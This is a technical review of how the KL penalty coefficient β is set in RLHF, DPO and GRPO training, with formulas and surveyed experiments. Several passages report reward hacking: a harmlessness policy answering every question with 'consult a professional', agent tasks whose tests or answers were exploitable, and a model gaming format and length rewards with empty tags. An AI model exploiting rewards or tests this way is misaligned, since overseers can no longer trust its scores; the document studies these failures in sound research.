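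They also trained with a range of coefficients, and each looser penalty led to a higher reward and a larger divergence. This confirms that β controls the drift, but it doesn't show which value is best, because a higher reward did not mean better answers in these experiments. Their final recipe, PPO-max, combines the KL penalty with reward normalisation and clipping, a pretraining term and several other techniques. It stayed stable for 10,000 steps, and they refer readers to their code for the full settings. Human judges preferred the resulting English model to the supervised one on 62% of harmlessness prompts and the supervised model on 5%, with the rest ties. On helpfulness prompts, they preferred the PPO-max model on 44% and the supervised model on 30%.

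Clipping the reward limits how far a policy can usefully diverge from the reference at a given β, much as a right-or-wrong reward does. If the reward is clipped to between −0.3 and 0.3, one of the ranges tested, no policy can gain more than 0.6 over the reference. At β = 0.05, the penalty on a policy more than 12 nats away exceeds 0.6, so that policy could not beat the reference.

### A larger reward model tolerates a lower β

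Most of these recipes changed several things at once. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) varied β under two reward models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, and kept the rest of the pipeline fixed. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model derived from Llama 2, on about 60,000 prompts, once each, with responses of up to 1,024 tokens. The KL reference was the supervised model.

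With the 13B reward model, average performance over 11 benchmarks dropped sharply as β fell. Performance declined less with the 70B reward model, and the best result came at a lower β. Ivison and colleagues therefore used 0.05 in general and 0.0325 with the 70B reward models. If the optimal divergence follows the inverse-square rule, it is about 2.4 times as large at the lower value.

| Reward model | β | GSM8K (school mathematics) | AlpacaEval 2 (wins judged by GPT-4) | Average of all benchmarks |
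|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B | 0.05 | 53.0% | 26.1% | 62.2 |
| 70B | 0.0325 | 58.0% | 26.7% | 62.8 |

Both reward models in the table were trained on UltraFeedback. The larger one improved the mathematics score by five points but the overall average by only 0.6. Each row also uses a different β, so the table shows the combined effect of a better reward model and a looser penalty.

This pattern matches Gao and colleagues' formulas, in which the best KL divergence increases with the size of the reward model. They measured quality with another reward model, whereas the benchmarks here include arithmetic with known answers and programs that must pass tests, so errors shared by two reward models cannot explain the match.

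The best β also depended on the benchmark. AlpacaEval 2 scores were highest at the lowest coefficient shown, while accuracy on GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, fell. Ivison and colleagues attribute the AlpacaEval 2 result to the fact that GPT-4 judged that benchmark and also provided the preferences used to train the reward model, so optimising harder against the reward model raised its scores.

Training for longer had similar effects to lowering β. When the researchers trained with the 70B reward model for three passes over the prompts, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept improving. GSM8K scores peaked after one pass, and scores on IFEval, which tests whether responses follow instructions such as a minimum word count, peaked after about half a pass. Both changes let the policy drift further and helped and harmed the same benchmarks, which fits the view that a KL penalty works largely like early stopping.

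The pilot experiments covered KL penalty coefficients (β) of 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05, and the general setting was the highest of these. Performance with the 13B reward model was still improving as β rose towards 0.05, so 0.05 may be too low for that model. An experiment at 0.1 would have tested this.

Ivison and colleagues did not normalise their rewards, and found PPO robust to the different score ranges of their reward models. This is a little surprising, because the KL penalty's relative strength depends on how widely the scores are spread. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation models, larger reward models gave more widely spread scores. If the same was true of Ivison and colleagues' models, the 70B reward model weakened the penalty at any given β, and lowering β weakened it further.

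One paper from this period used a fixed KL coefficient and noted that most recent implementations had abandoned adaptive control. Of the open PPO codebases it compared with its own, only Quark's had an adaptive controller. KL targets in nats had largely disappeared from this line of work within five years of their introduction.

### The same β with a different reference

*SALSA* (2024) replaces the supervised model used as the reference in the KL penalty with a "model soup", made by averaging the weights of two supervised models. The experiments covered Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2B. For ordinary PPO, the researchers started with β = 0.2, which they call optimal. When they lowered it to 0.01, the model ended up producing gibberish, but with the soup as the reference, 0.01 gave the best win rate.

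Their explanation is that good policies lie all around the line between the two supervised models, so the policy can safely go further from a point on that line than from either end. The result is consistent with this, but it does not show how much further the policy can go from the soup, because the coefficients tried with ordinary PPO differ by a factor of twenty and PPO might also have worked at 0.05.

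Llama 2's 7B model also trained at 0.01, so the failure at that value does not by itself show that 7B models need a strong penalty. Meta whitened its rewards, had far more preference data, started from a model that had already learned from a 70B one, and stopped its runs early. These differences may explain why the outcomes differed.

*SALSA* also notes that an empty response has zero divergence. The penalty is summed over tokens, so shortening a response can reduce it. With a drift of 0.1 nats per token and β = 0.2, the penalty is 4 points of reward for 200 tokens and 2 points for 100. At β = 0.01, the same shortening reduces the penalty by only 0.1 points. High coefficients can therefore push a policy towards shorter responses, which may hide or offset a reward model's bias towards long answers.

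*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also uses a coefficient of 0.01. It trains with Re++, a simpler relative of PPO, and its reference is the starting checkpoint. Prompts and responses could be up to 2,048 tokens long. If the policy diverges from the reference by 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token response accumulates 20 nats and loses 0.2 points, so the penalty is again light. The researchers scheduled the learning rate to fall to a tenth of its initial value over 300 steps, but stopped training at step 200. As with InstructGPT and Llama 2, the published β is only one of several limits on the policy.

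### Choosing β to reach a given divergence

A comparison between two reward functions is unfair if one policy drifts further than the other. Ziegler and colleagues solved this with a controller, while *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) used fixed coefficients and predicted the divergence each would produce.

They were testing a replacement for the raw reward:

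u(x, y) = ln σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) )

σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of winning, and r_ref is the score of a response that is good enough. For helpfulness, r_ref was the estimated 85th percentile of the supervised model's scores on the prompt. The new reward rises almost linearly for poor responses and flattens out for good ones.

Suppose one response beats the good-enough response 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their raw scores differ by 2.31, and at β = 0.1 the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better one by about 11 billion. Their transformed rewards differ by 0.009, which raises the odds by 9%. People would hardly notice the difference between the two responses, and a reward model can't measure it reliably, so optimizing the raw reward causes a lot of divergence for very little improvement.

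The transformation shrinks the differences between good responses, so any given β becomes a stronger penalty. Wang and colleagues accordingly used lower coefficients with the transformed reward to reach the same divergences. They published each as β/(1 + β), a weight like GopherCite's. Converted back, the values are:

| Goal | β with the raw reward | β with the transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.088 to 0.285 | 0.020 to 0.140 |
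| Harmlessness | 0.203 to 0.471 | 0.033 to 0.285 |

If the ends of each pair of ranges were meant to match, equal divergence required a β about half as large at the strict end and one-sixth to one-quarter as large at the loose end. The gap widens because a policy that has drifted further has more responses on the flat part of the curve.

Wang and colleagues mention a heuristic for predicting the final divergence but do not describe it. The coefficients they chose give a strong hint. These are the eight for helpfulness with the raw reward:

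| β | 0.285 | 0.192 | 0.152 | 0.129 | 0.111 | 0.101 | 0.094 | 0.088 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/β² | 12 | 27 | 43 | 60 | 81 | 97 | 113 | 129 |

1/β² rises in nearly equal steps of about 16 across these coefficients, and of about 4 across the six values for harmlessness. If the divergence is proportional to 1/β², as it is for normally distributed scores, both series would produce evenly spaced divergences. The coefficients for the transformed reward do not follow this pattern, which makes sense for a reward that levels off.

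With this rule, a developer can choose β for a target divergence after a single trial run. The 2020 summarisation policies trained against rm3 roughly followed it. One of them reached 9.4 nats with β = 0.07, so a developer who wanted 14 nats would set β to 0.07 × √(9.4/14), or about 0.057.

The method also requires runs long enough to converge. Wang and colleagues trained every policy for 20,000 steps, which they found sufficient. If a run stops early, as Llama 2's did, its final KL divergence depends on when it stopped as well as on β.

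The transformed reward produced better policies than the raw reward at every KL divergence from the supervised model, according to two separate judges. The policies trained on the raw reward improved at first and then got worse. By about 14 nats, the raw-reward policy trained for harmlessness was giving much the same answer to different questions and telling users to talk to a therapist, doctor or lawyer.

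OpenAI's final 6.7B summarisation policy was also 14 nats from its supervised model, and people liked its summaries. The harmlessness policy may well have drifted less per token, since it could write up to 256 tokens, compared with 48 for the summaries. But its reward model had only 220 million parameters, and a policy can easily score well on harmlessness by writing "consult a professional". A target of 14 nats would have suited the summarisation project but not the harmlessness one.

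### How developers arrived at their values

| Recipe | β | Reason given with the value |
|---|---|---|
| Touvron and colleagues, 7B and 13B | 0.01 | none |
| Touvron and colleagues, 34B and 70B | 0.005 | none |
| *Qwen Technical Report* | 0.04 | none |
| *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* | 0.05 | stability in long runs |
| Ivison and colleagues | 0.05 or 0.0325 | benchmark results in pilot runs |
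| *SALSA*, ordinary PPO | 0.2 | called optimal; 0.01 gave gibberish |
| Wang and colleagues, raw helpfulness reward | 0.088 to 0.285 | to reach chosen divergences |
| *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* | 0.01 | none |

The most informative method is a sweep evaluated by a measure other than the training reward. Ouyang and colleagues used human ratings for InstructGPT, and Ivison and colleagues used benchmarks. The quality of a sweep's results depends on the measure used, as the conflict between AlpacaEval 2 and GSM8K shows, and the results apply only to one reward model and one length of training.

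Reusing a published KL coefficient takes less work than tuning a new one. Huang and colleagues took 0.05 from the 2020 summarisation project along with nearly all its other settings, which is the safest way to reuse a coefficient. Copying the coefficient alone is riskier, because the new project may scale its rewards differently or use a weaker reward model. Even with nearly all the settings copied, the approach failed for two of Huang and colleagues' smallest models.

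Some developers look for a coefficient at which training does not collapse. This was the main concern in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, and *SALSA* similarly reports gibberish at a coefficient of 0.01. A collapse shows that β was too low for that setup, but checking for collapse can't reveal when β is too high, because a policy that barely moves is also stable.

Matching methods on divergence makes comparisons between them fair but doesn't show which divergence is best. Wang and colleagues answered that question by training a series of policies and plotting quality against divergence. They used matching to space the policies across a range of divergences.

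A developer could also fix β, measure the divergence after training and discard any policy that exceeds a limit. On the summarisation task, a limit of 40 nats would have rejected both of Huang and colleagues' failed runs, which reached about 50 and 85 nats. It would also have rejected the 2.8B DPO model in the *REBEL* experiments, which reached 64 nats but still beat the human-written summaries slightly more than half the time. A divergence limit is therefore more useful for choosing which policies to examine closely than which to discard.

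## The β of direct preference optimization, 2023 to 2026

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains directly on comparison pairs. Rafailov and colleagues derived it from the same penalised objective that PPO maximises, so it keeps a frozen reference policy and a coefficient β. In DPO, β is part of the loss function, where it converts a change in the policy's probabilities into a predicted human preference. DPO never measures a divergence and subtracts β times that amount.

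### From the optimal policy to a loss

Rearranging the formula for the optimal policy, in which Z(x) is constant for each prompt, gives

r(x, y) = β · ln [ π(y | x) / ρ(y | x) ] + β · ln Z(x)

The predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function. Both responses answer the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. Write y_w for the response that people preferred and y_l for the other, and define the margin

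m = ln [ π(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x) ] − ln [ π(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x) ]

The predicted probability of the human choice is then σ(β · m), and DPO minimises

loss = −ln σ(β · m)

Training starts with the policy equal to the reference, so the margin m is 0 and the prediction is 50%. β determines how far m must move from 0 to reach any other prediction.

| β | Margin for a 73% preference (nats) | Margin for a 90% preference (nats) |
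|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 22 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 220 |

The 73% column lists 1/β, because σ(1) = 0.73. At β = 0.5, the policy predicts a 73% preference for the preferred response once it has raised that response's odds against the other by a factor of 7.4.

If many people judged each pair and 73% of them chose the same response, these margins would minimise the loss. But a typical dataset has one judgement per pair, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, whatever the value of β. If the policy could memorise the pairs, training would push every margin towards infinity.

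### Two opposite readings of β

The margin's growth slows because each pair's influence on training fades. The gradient of the loss with respect to the margin m has size β · σ(−β · m), which measures how strongly a pair pushes the policy to widen its margin.

| Margin (nats) | Push at β = 0.1 | Push at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.038 | 0.038 |
| 10 | 0.027 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |

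The larger β produces an update five times as strong at the start, but only one-eighth as strong once the margin reaches 10 nats. This explains why papers disagree about what β means. Most treat a larger β as keeping the policy closer to the reference, as in PPO. *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes a larger β as a stronger update and a smaller one as tighter anchoring to the reference. That description fits the start of training and the more common one fits the end, so which is right for a given run depends on how far the run gets.

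### Why β does not fix the divergence

PPO's penalty applies to responses the policy has just generated, so it counts any drift that appears in them. DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios of the two responses in each pair. A margin of 10 nats can mean that the preferred response became more probable and the rejected one less so, or that both became far less probable and the rejected one's log-probability fell by 10 nats more. In the second case, the lost probability goes to responses nobody has compared.

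*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* illustrates this with three possible responses and two contradictory judgements, A over B and B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally probable, even if both probabilities are close to zero. Suppose the reference gives A and B 49.95% each and C 0.1%. At every value of β, a policy that gives them 0.5%, 0.5% and 99% has the same loss as the reference, but its KL divergence from the reference is 6.8 nats.

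In real runs, the probability of the preferred responses often falls during training, which the same paper argues is to be expected. Developers usually fine-tune the reference ρ on the preferred responses, so the average of ln(π/ρ) over those responses is roughly −KL(ρ ‖ π), which is never positive and falls as the policy π moves away from the reference. As this average fell, win rates rose at first and then declined.

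Even at a fixed β, the final KL divergence depends on the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and the preference pairs. *Scaling Laws* trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 summary comparisons at seven values of β. A lower β led to a higher KL divergence, but the 1B model diverged much further than the larger ones at the same β, and divergence kept rising throughout the single pass over the data. At the lowest values of β, most runs performed best after a quarter of the pass and then got worse.

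Identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant whose loss is lowest at a finite margin proportional to 1/β, generally ended at lower divergences than DPO with the same coefficient. This suggests that DPO's lack of such a margin affects divergence in practice.

### Divergence measured across a sweep of β

In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) varied β and kept the other settings fixed. He trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, using plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0002. Each result is an average over five random seeds.

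The trained policy was 0.54 nats per token from the reference at β = 0.01 and 0.83 at β = 0.002. Reducing β further hardly changed the distance. Over a 200-token response, these two distances amount to 108 and 166 nats. Under the inverse-square rule for the optimal policy, making β five times smaller would have increased the divergence 25-fold, but here it increased by about half.

Kruzhilov's explanation is that training on a pair effectively stops when its push falls below some tolerance τ, which stands for noise in the updates, the decay of the learning rate and the limited length of the run. Setting β · σ(−β · m) = τ gives the margin at which this happens:

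m = ln(β/τ − 1) / β

The push never exceeds its starting value, β/2, so the policy does not start to change when β is below 2τ. The margin is largest at β of about 4.6τ and shrinks above that. Kruzhilov estimated τ at 0.0006 from the peak in his sweep, which means the policy does not change below β = 0.0012 and the margin peaks near β = 0.0028.

With that τ, the formula gives margins of about 425 nats at β = 0.002 and 275 nats at β = 0.01. Their ratio, 0.65, matches that of the two measured divergences. The agreement is encouraging but is weaker evidence than it looks, because τ comes from the same sweep and the formula describes an idealised margin on one pair, not a KL divergence.

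Most published recipes use adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, which divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size and so cancel much of β's effect on the step. Kruzhilov found the same weak training with AdamW, but only at very small β, and he trained only small add-on matrices, not all the model's weights. With an adaptive optimiser and the usual β values of 0.01 to 0.5, a smaller β probably still leads to more drift, as in the Pythia experiments.

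The sweep also showed that the loss does not indicate divergence. The loss depends only on the product β · m, so halving β and doubling the margin m leaves it unchanged. Two of Kruzhilov's runs on another dataset, UltraFeedback, had nearly identical validation losses, although one used β = 0.01 with a learning rate of 0.001 and the other used β = 0.02 with a learning rate of 0.0005. Their divergences differed by a factor of about three, and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. A similar pair of runs on HelpSteer3 differed tenfold in divergence.

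Rafailov and colleagues had avoided this problem in the original paper by measuring the KL divergence directly. They trained models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using DPO with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with target KLs of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats. They recorded each policy's average reward and sequence KL every 100 steps. DPO had the higher reward at every KL value. It did not show the same advantage in the *REBEL* summarisation results.

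### Published settings

The DPO paper used β = 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. It gives no reason for either value and says the researchers "did not meaningfully tune" β for the summarisation results. Many later projects nevertheless started from 0.1.

*Zephyr* (2023) describes a chat model built on Mistral 7B and trained with β = 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. The final model was trained for three passes over the preference data. Meta replaced PPO with DPO after Llama 2 because DPO needed less computation for large models and did better, especially at following instructions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the same β of 0.1 but a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, twenty times Zephyr's. Meta trained mainly on recent comparisons of responses from its best earlier models.

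Nvidia's rerun of the Zephyr recipe shows how little one can infer from β alone. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024) used a β of 0.0003, less than 1/300 of Zephyr's. The resulting model scored 7.60 on MT-Bench, a test of chat quality, compared with 7.34 for the original. Nvidia's supervised model also scored slightly higher before DPO, which added 0.83 points in the rerun and 0.70 in the original.

At β = 0.0003, a 73% preference requires a margin of 3,333 nats. A pair that already has a margin of 30 nats keeps more than 99% of its initial gradient weight, compared with 9% at β = 0.1. The loss therefore did almost nothing to slow the policy's drift, so the other settings must have limited it. The peak learning rate was a fifth of Zephyr's, and training lasted at most 300 steps of 512 pairs each. With Zephyr's batches of 32, the same number of pairs would have taken 4,800 steps.

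Raising β can also correct faulty output. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on preferences collected for the project, generally with β = 0.05. The 70B model optimised for "self-expression values" ended its responses by counting upwards or repeating itself, so the researchers raised β to 0.2. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, forty times Zephyr's, and lowering it might have worked too.

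| Recipe | β | Peak learning rate | Reason given with the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues, default | 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ | none |
| Rafailov and colleagues, TL;DR | 0.5 | 10⁻⁶ | none |
| *Zephyr* | 0.1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | none |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | 0.1 | 10⁻⁵ | none |
| *NeMo-Aligner* | 0.0003 | 10⁻⁷ | none |
| *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* | 0.05 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | none |
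| The same, one 70B model | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.05 led to repetition |

In theory, DPO's β is on the same scale as PPO's KL coefficient when rewards are in log-odds. A β of 0.1 would then be five times as strict as InstructGPT's 0.02 and a hundred times as strict as Anthropic's 0.001. This comparison holds only for the optimal policy, which these recipes may not reach.

### Sums and averages

All these values assume that the code adds up log-ratios over a whole response. Some implementations take the average per token instead, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that the two choices penalise length differently. They also put β on different scales. In the length-normalised version, the margin is

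m = (1/n_w) · ln [ π(y_w | x) / ρ(y_w | x) ] − (1/n_l) · ln [ π(y_l | x) / ρ(y_l | x) ]

where n_w and n_l are the numbers of tokens in the two responses. Take β = 5 and two responses of 500 tokens. Each nat of sequence log-ratio then counts for 5/500 = 0.01, as it would in ordinary DPO with β = 0.01. A 73% preference requires an average difference of 0.2 nats per token, or 100 nats in total. A coefficient that looks fifty times stricter than 0.1 is in fact ten times looser.

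The equivalent coefficient in ordinary DPO depends on response length. For two 50-token responses, β = 5 corresponds to 0.1. If the preferred response has 500 tokens and the rejected one has 250, each nat has a weight of 0.01 in the preferred response and 0.02 in the rejected one, so no single coefficient can match both weights.

### How researchers tune β

The original values of 0.1 and 0.5 became a common range. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) cites 0.1 to 0.5 as the DPO researchers' recommendation, but its own experiments mostly kept β at 0.1 and tuned the learning rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still advises starting at 0.1 and searching between 0.05 and 0.5.

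Several experiments favour lower values. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), reducing β generally improved the AlpacaEval 2 results of two 7B models until β became too small. A smaller β also tends to produce longer answers, which some automatic judges favour. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) added a length penalty to separate this effect from gains in quality. With the penalty, models trained at β = 0.01 and 0.05 wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO models at β = 0.5. They still diverged further from the reference model and won more comparisons, so length does not account for all of the benefit of a lower β.

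The choice of β can depend on the metric used to tune it. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025) chose β by reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs with a positive margin. Accuracy was highest at 0.01, the smallest value tried, for every model from 135 million to 8 billion parameters. But the Pythia experiments found little or no relation between reward accuracy and the win rate of DPO models, so this result is weak evidence that 0.01 gave the best responses.

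β and the learning rate also have to suit each other. The search in *Pre-DPO* (2025) first tried seven values of β from 0.005 to 1.0 at one learning rate, then four learning rates for the best two settings. That takes fewer runs than trying every combination, but it can miss a β that works well only at a learning rate outside the first stage.

Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters at combinations of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04) and learning rate (1, 2 and 4 × 10⁻⁶), and added further settings for each size. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win an estimated 84.5% of comparisons. DPO's improvement over the supervised model was only 176 points, and the worst settings left the model weaker than it was before DPO.

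The best settings did not transfer reliably between model sizes or preference datasets, and they also depended on the goal. For the 4B model, β = 0.01 was best both for chat and for a set of fixed tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following, but the best learning rate was 4 × 10⁻⁷ for chat and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the fixed tests.

Choosing the run with the lowest validation loss worked badly. On a scale where 0 is the best available configuration for chat and 1 the worst, these choices averaged 0.62, and for the smallest model the chosen configuration was the worst of all. β's direct effect on the loss only partly explains this, because the loss also did not consistently predict chat performance among runs with the same β. Chat scores after 20% to 30% of training gave a useful ranking of the configurations, so a developer can test many combinations briefly and finish only the promising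 ones.

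## Reasoning and agent training, 2024 to 2026: small coefficients and none

From 2024, developers increasingly trained language models on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers and code with tests. Verifiable rewards replaced the reward model, which removed much of the original reason for a KL penalty. Coefficients in this work range from 0.04 down to 0.0001, and some prominent 2026 recipes set β to 0. Those recipes limit the policy's distance from the model that generated the latest batch of responses, instead of using a KL penalty to limit its distance from the starting model.

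### How GRPO works

Much of this training uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 with their mathematics model DeepSeekMath. PPO normally trains a second network to predict how much reward to expect, so that it can tell whether a response did better or worse than usual. GRPO replaces this network with a comparison between several responses to the same prompt:

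1. The policy generates a group of responses to one prompt.
2. A checker gives each response a reward, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training code subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
4. The code applies the advantage to every token in the response. Tokens in better-than-average responses become more probable and tokens in the others less so, with PPO's clipping to restrain each change.
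5. The code adds β times an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference policy to the loss.

If two out of eight responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the update. The KL term still pulls the policy back towards the reference.

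### A penalty in the loss

RLHF pipelines based on PPO subtract the KL penalty from the reward before calculating advantages. GRPO instead adds the penalty to the loss as a separate term. It divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation but doesn't rescale the penalty, so the effective strength of a given penalty coefficient β varies with the prompt.

The position of the penalty also changes its gradient. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, split the gradient of an estimated divergence k into two parts:

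∇E[k] = E[ ∇k ] + E[ k · ∇ ln π(y | x) ]

The gradient of the expected KL estimate k has two parts. The first holds the sampled responses fixed and changes the probabilities that enter k, and the second reflects how a changed policy generates different responses. A penalty in the loss supplies only the first part, because automatic differentiation can't pass through the sampling step, and a penalty in the reward supplies only the second. If k is the plain difference of log-probabilities, the first part averages zero, so the penalty belongs in the reward and does nothing on average in the loss at any β. GRPO uses another estimator, whose gradient is biased whether the penalty is in the loss or the reward.

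Shah and colleagues compared these arrangements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems with several values of β. GRPO's arrangement trained stably despite its bias, but training with an unbiased gradient produced models that did better on mathematics and on college physics, chemistry and biology questions outside the training. A β of 0.04 in GRPO's loss is therefore a different penalty from a β of 0.04 in PPO's reward, even with the same reference and rewards.

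### From 0.04 to 0.0001

DeepSeekMath used a coefficient of 0.04, which *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) cites as an example of the values commonly used with verifiable rewards. That is twice InstructGPT's 0.02, but the rewards are on different scales. In the first section's example, where the reward is 0 or 1, going from 10% accuracy to 100% requires a KL of 2.3 nats. At β = 0.04, the penalty lowers the objective by 0.09, while the average reward rises by 0.9.

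In practice, training moves a model further from the reference than accuracy requires, and this drift adds up over the long responses that reasoning models write. At 0.01 nats per token, a 10,000-token response is 100 nats from the reference. The KL penalty is then 4 at β = 0.04, which is four times the reward for a correct answer, compared with 0.1 at β = 0.001 and 0.01 at β = 0.0001. GRPO averages both the reward term and the KL term over the response's tokens, so the balance between them is unchanged. A coefficient that suits short answers could therefore hold back a model that needs thousands of tokens to solve a problem.

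Some later work uses smaller values. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, used a KL coefficient of 0.001 for both methods when training language models on GSM8K. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found a benefit from coefficients as small as 0.0001.

At the other extreme, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* tested β = 1 as a stress test. The paper changed its recipe in twelve ways, with 70 runs for each setting, and counted how many successful groups of samples a run needed. Runs that combined the penalty with division by the group's standard deviation needed about as many successful groups as runs with neither. A plausible reason is that the standard deviation of 0-or-1 rewards can't exceed 0.5, so the division at least doubles the reward signal and offsets part of the penalty.

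Reasoning and agent training almost never uses KL targets in nats. Lambert notes that a rewrite of the TRL library removed its adaptive KL controller. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) has a fixed β of 0.05 in its training code, open-instruct. That value is a poor guide to Ai2's practice, because two of its runs with the same code, described below, used a β of 0.

### Why developers dropped the penalty

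The most general argument for β = 0 is that a check on the answer is much harder to exploit than a reward model. If the checker is sound, a policy that scores higher on mathematics problems is solving more of them, so distance from the reference is no longer a sign that the score has become unreliable. The penalty then mainly slows learning. According to *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, DAPO, a 2025 open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning, took this position and advocated removing the penalty to improve performance.

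*GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on an open-weight model of 744 billion parameters, gives the same reason for removing the KL term. For the reasoning stage, its team started from IcePop, an existing variant of GRPO, and removed the term "to accelerate RL improvement". In this stage, the model trained on mathematics, science, code and problems that require tools, with rewards of 0 or 1. The team doesn't report a comparison of runs with and without the term, so the size of the acceleration is unknown.

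Lambert reports that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 also have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. Leaving out the reference policy saves computation, because a KL penalty requires a second model to process every response the policy generates. The saving is considerable for Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, although Lambert does not give this as Moonshot's reason.

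Ai2's public logs include a GRPO run with no KL penalty (β = 0), which started from the base model OLMo 2 7B without supervised fine-tuning. Over about a million episodes, the reward climbed, while the measured KL from the base model rose at first and then fluctuated. Lambert calls this pattern healthy. The KL was logged but not penalized, so something else about the run kept it from climbing steadily.

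Many checkers are not sound, which weakens the argument from sound checkers. In *Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an agent worked on tasks in a command-line terminal, and another language model had written both the tasks and their tests. The team had GPT 5.6 Sol review 14,601 tasks, and it judged that 76% had tests too weak to confirm that the agent had finished the job. In another 11%, the answer or the tests were visible to the agent from the start.

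They repaired most of the faulty tasks and dropped the rest. A 9-billion-parameter model trained on the repaired set scored 65.6% on Terminal-Bench Lite, a benchmark of terminal tasks, compared with 59.8% for one trained on the original set. Errors in a reward model are hard to find and fix one at a time, but developers can rewrite weak tests, and here this raised the score without a KL penalty.

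Rewards for format are even easier to exploit. In the visual-spatial experiments, the model was supposed to describe its observations before answering, but it sometimes left the description empty and gave only the answer. After the researchers added a reward for length, some responses contained extra pairs of empty tags. The researchers again concluded that the reward functions needed more work.

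### Limiting drift from the sampler

Training agents changed which kind of policy drift causes problems. An agent that fixes a program or searches the web issues a command, reads the output and decides what to do next, sometimes dozens of times. *Tmax* allowed up to 64 steps and 65,536 tokens per attempt. Because some attempts take far longer than others, developers usually run a sampler and a trainer in parallel. The sampler generates attempts with a recent copy of the policy, and the trainer updates the policy on whatever attempts have arrived.

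The sampler and the trainer can calculate different probabilities for two reasons. The sampler's copy of the model may be several updates old, and its software, which is built for speed, gives slightly different results even with identical weights. Large differences produce wrong updates, for the same reason that PPO has to keep each update small. Lambert, a co-author of *Tmax*, thinks this problem now limits agent training more than drift from the initial model does. He reports that there were no instabilities in the *Tmax* work in tasks with fewer than five agent turns, and that they became more common beyond ten.

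*GLM-5*'s reasoning stage accounts for differences between the token probabilities calculated by the training and sampling software. For each token, the code divides the training software's probability by the sampling software's, both calculated at the same weights. If the ratio is between 1/2 and 2, the token is weighted by the ratio in the update; otherwise its weight is zero. The report calls this bound β and gives its value as 2, which a reader could easily mistake for a very large KL coefficient.

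For asynchronous agent training, GLM-5 uses a simpler ratio, the current policy's probability for a token divided by the probability the sampler recorded when generating it. This ratio accounts for both any lag in the sampler's weights and the numerical mismatch between the sampler and the trainer. The code again ignores tokens whose ratio falls outside a set range, and it discards whole attempts if the oldest model version that contributed to them is too far behind the current one.

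Ivison and colleagues instead used divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO), a variant of GRPO that limits the total variation distance between the two distributions. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all possible tokens. DPPO approximates it by considering only two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token, so the distance is the absolute difference between the two probabilities of the sampled token. They set the limit at 0.1.

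| Sampler's probability | Trainer's probability | Ratio | Difference | Within a ratio of 1/2 to 2 | Within a difference of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 0.002 | no | yes |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 1.04 | 0.02 | yes | yes |
| 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.15 | yes | no |

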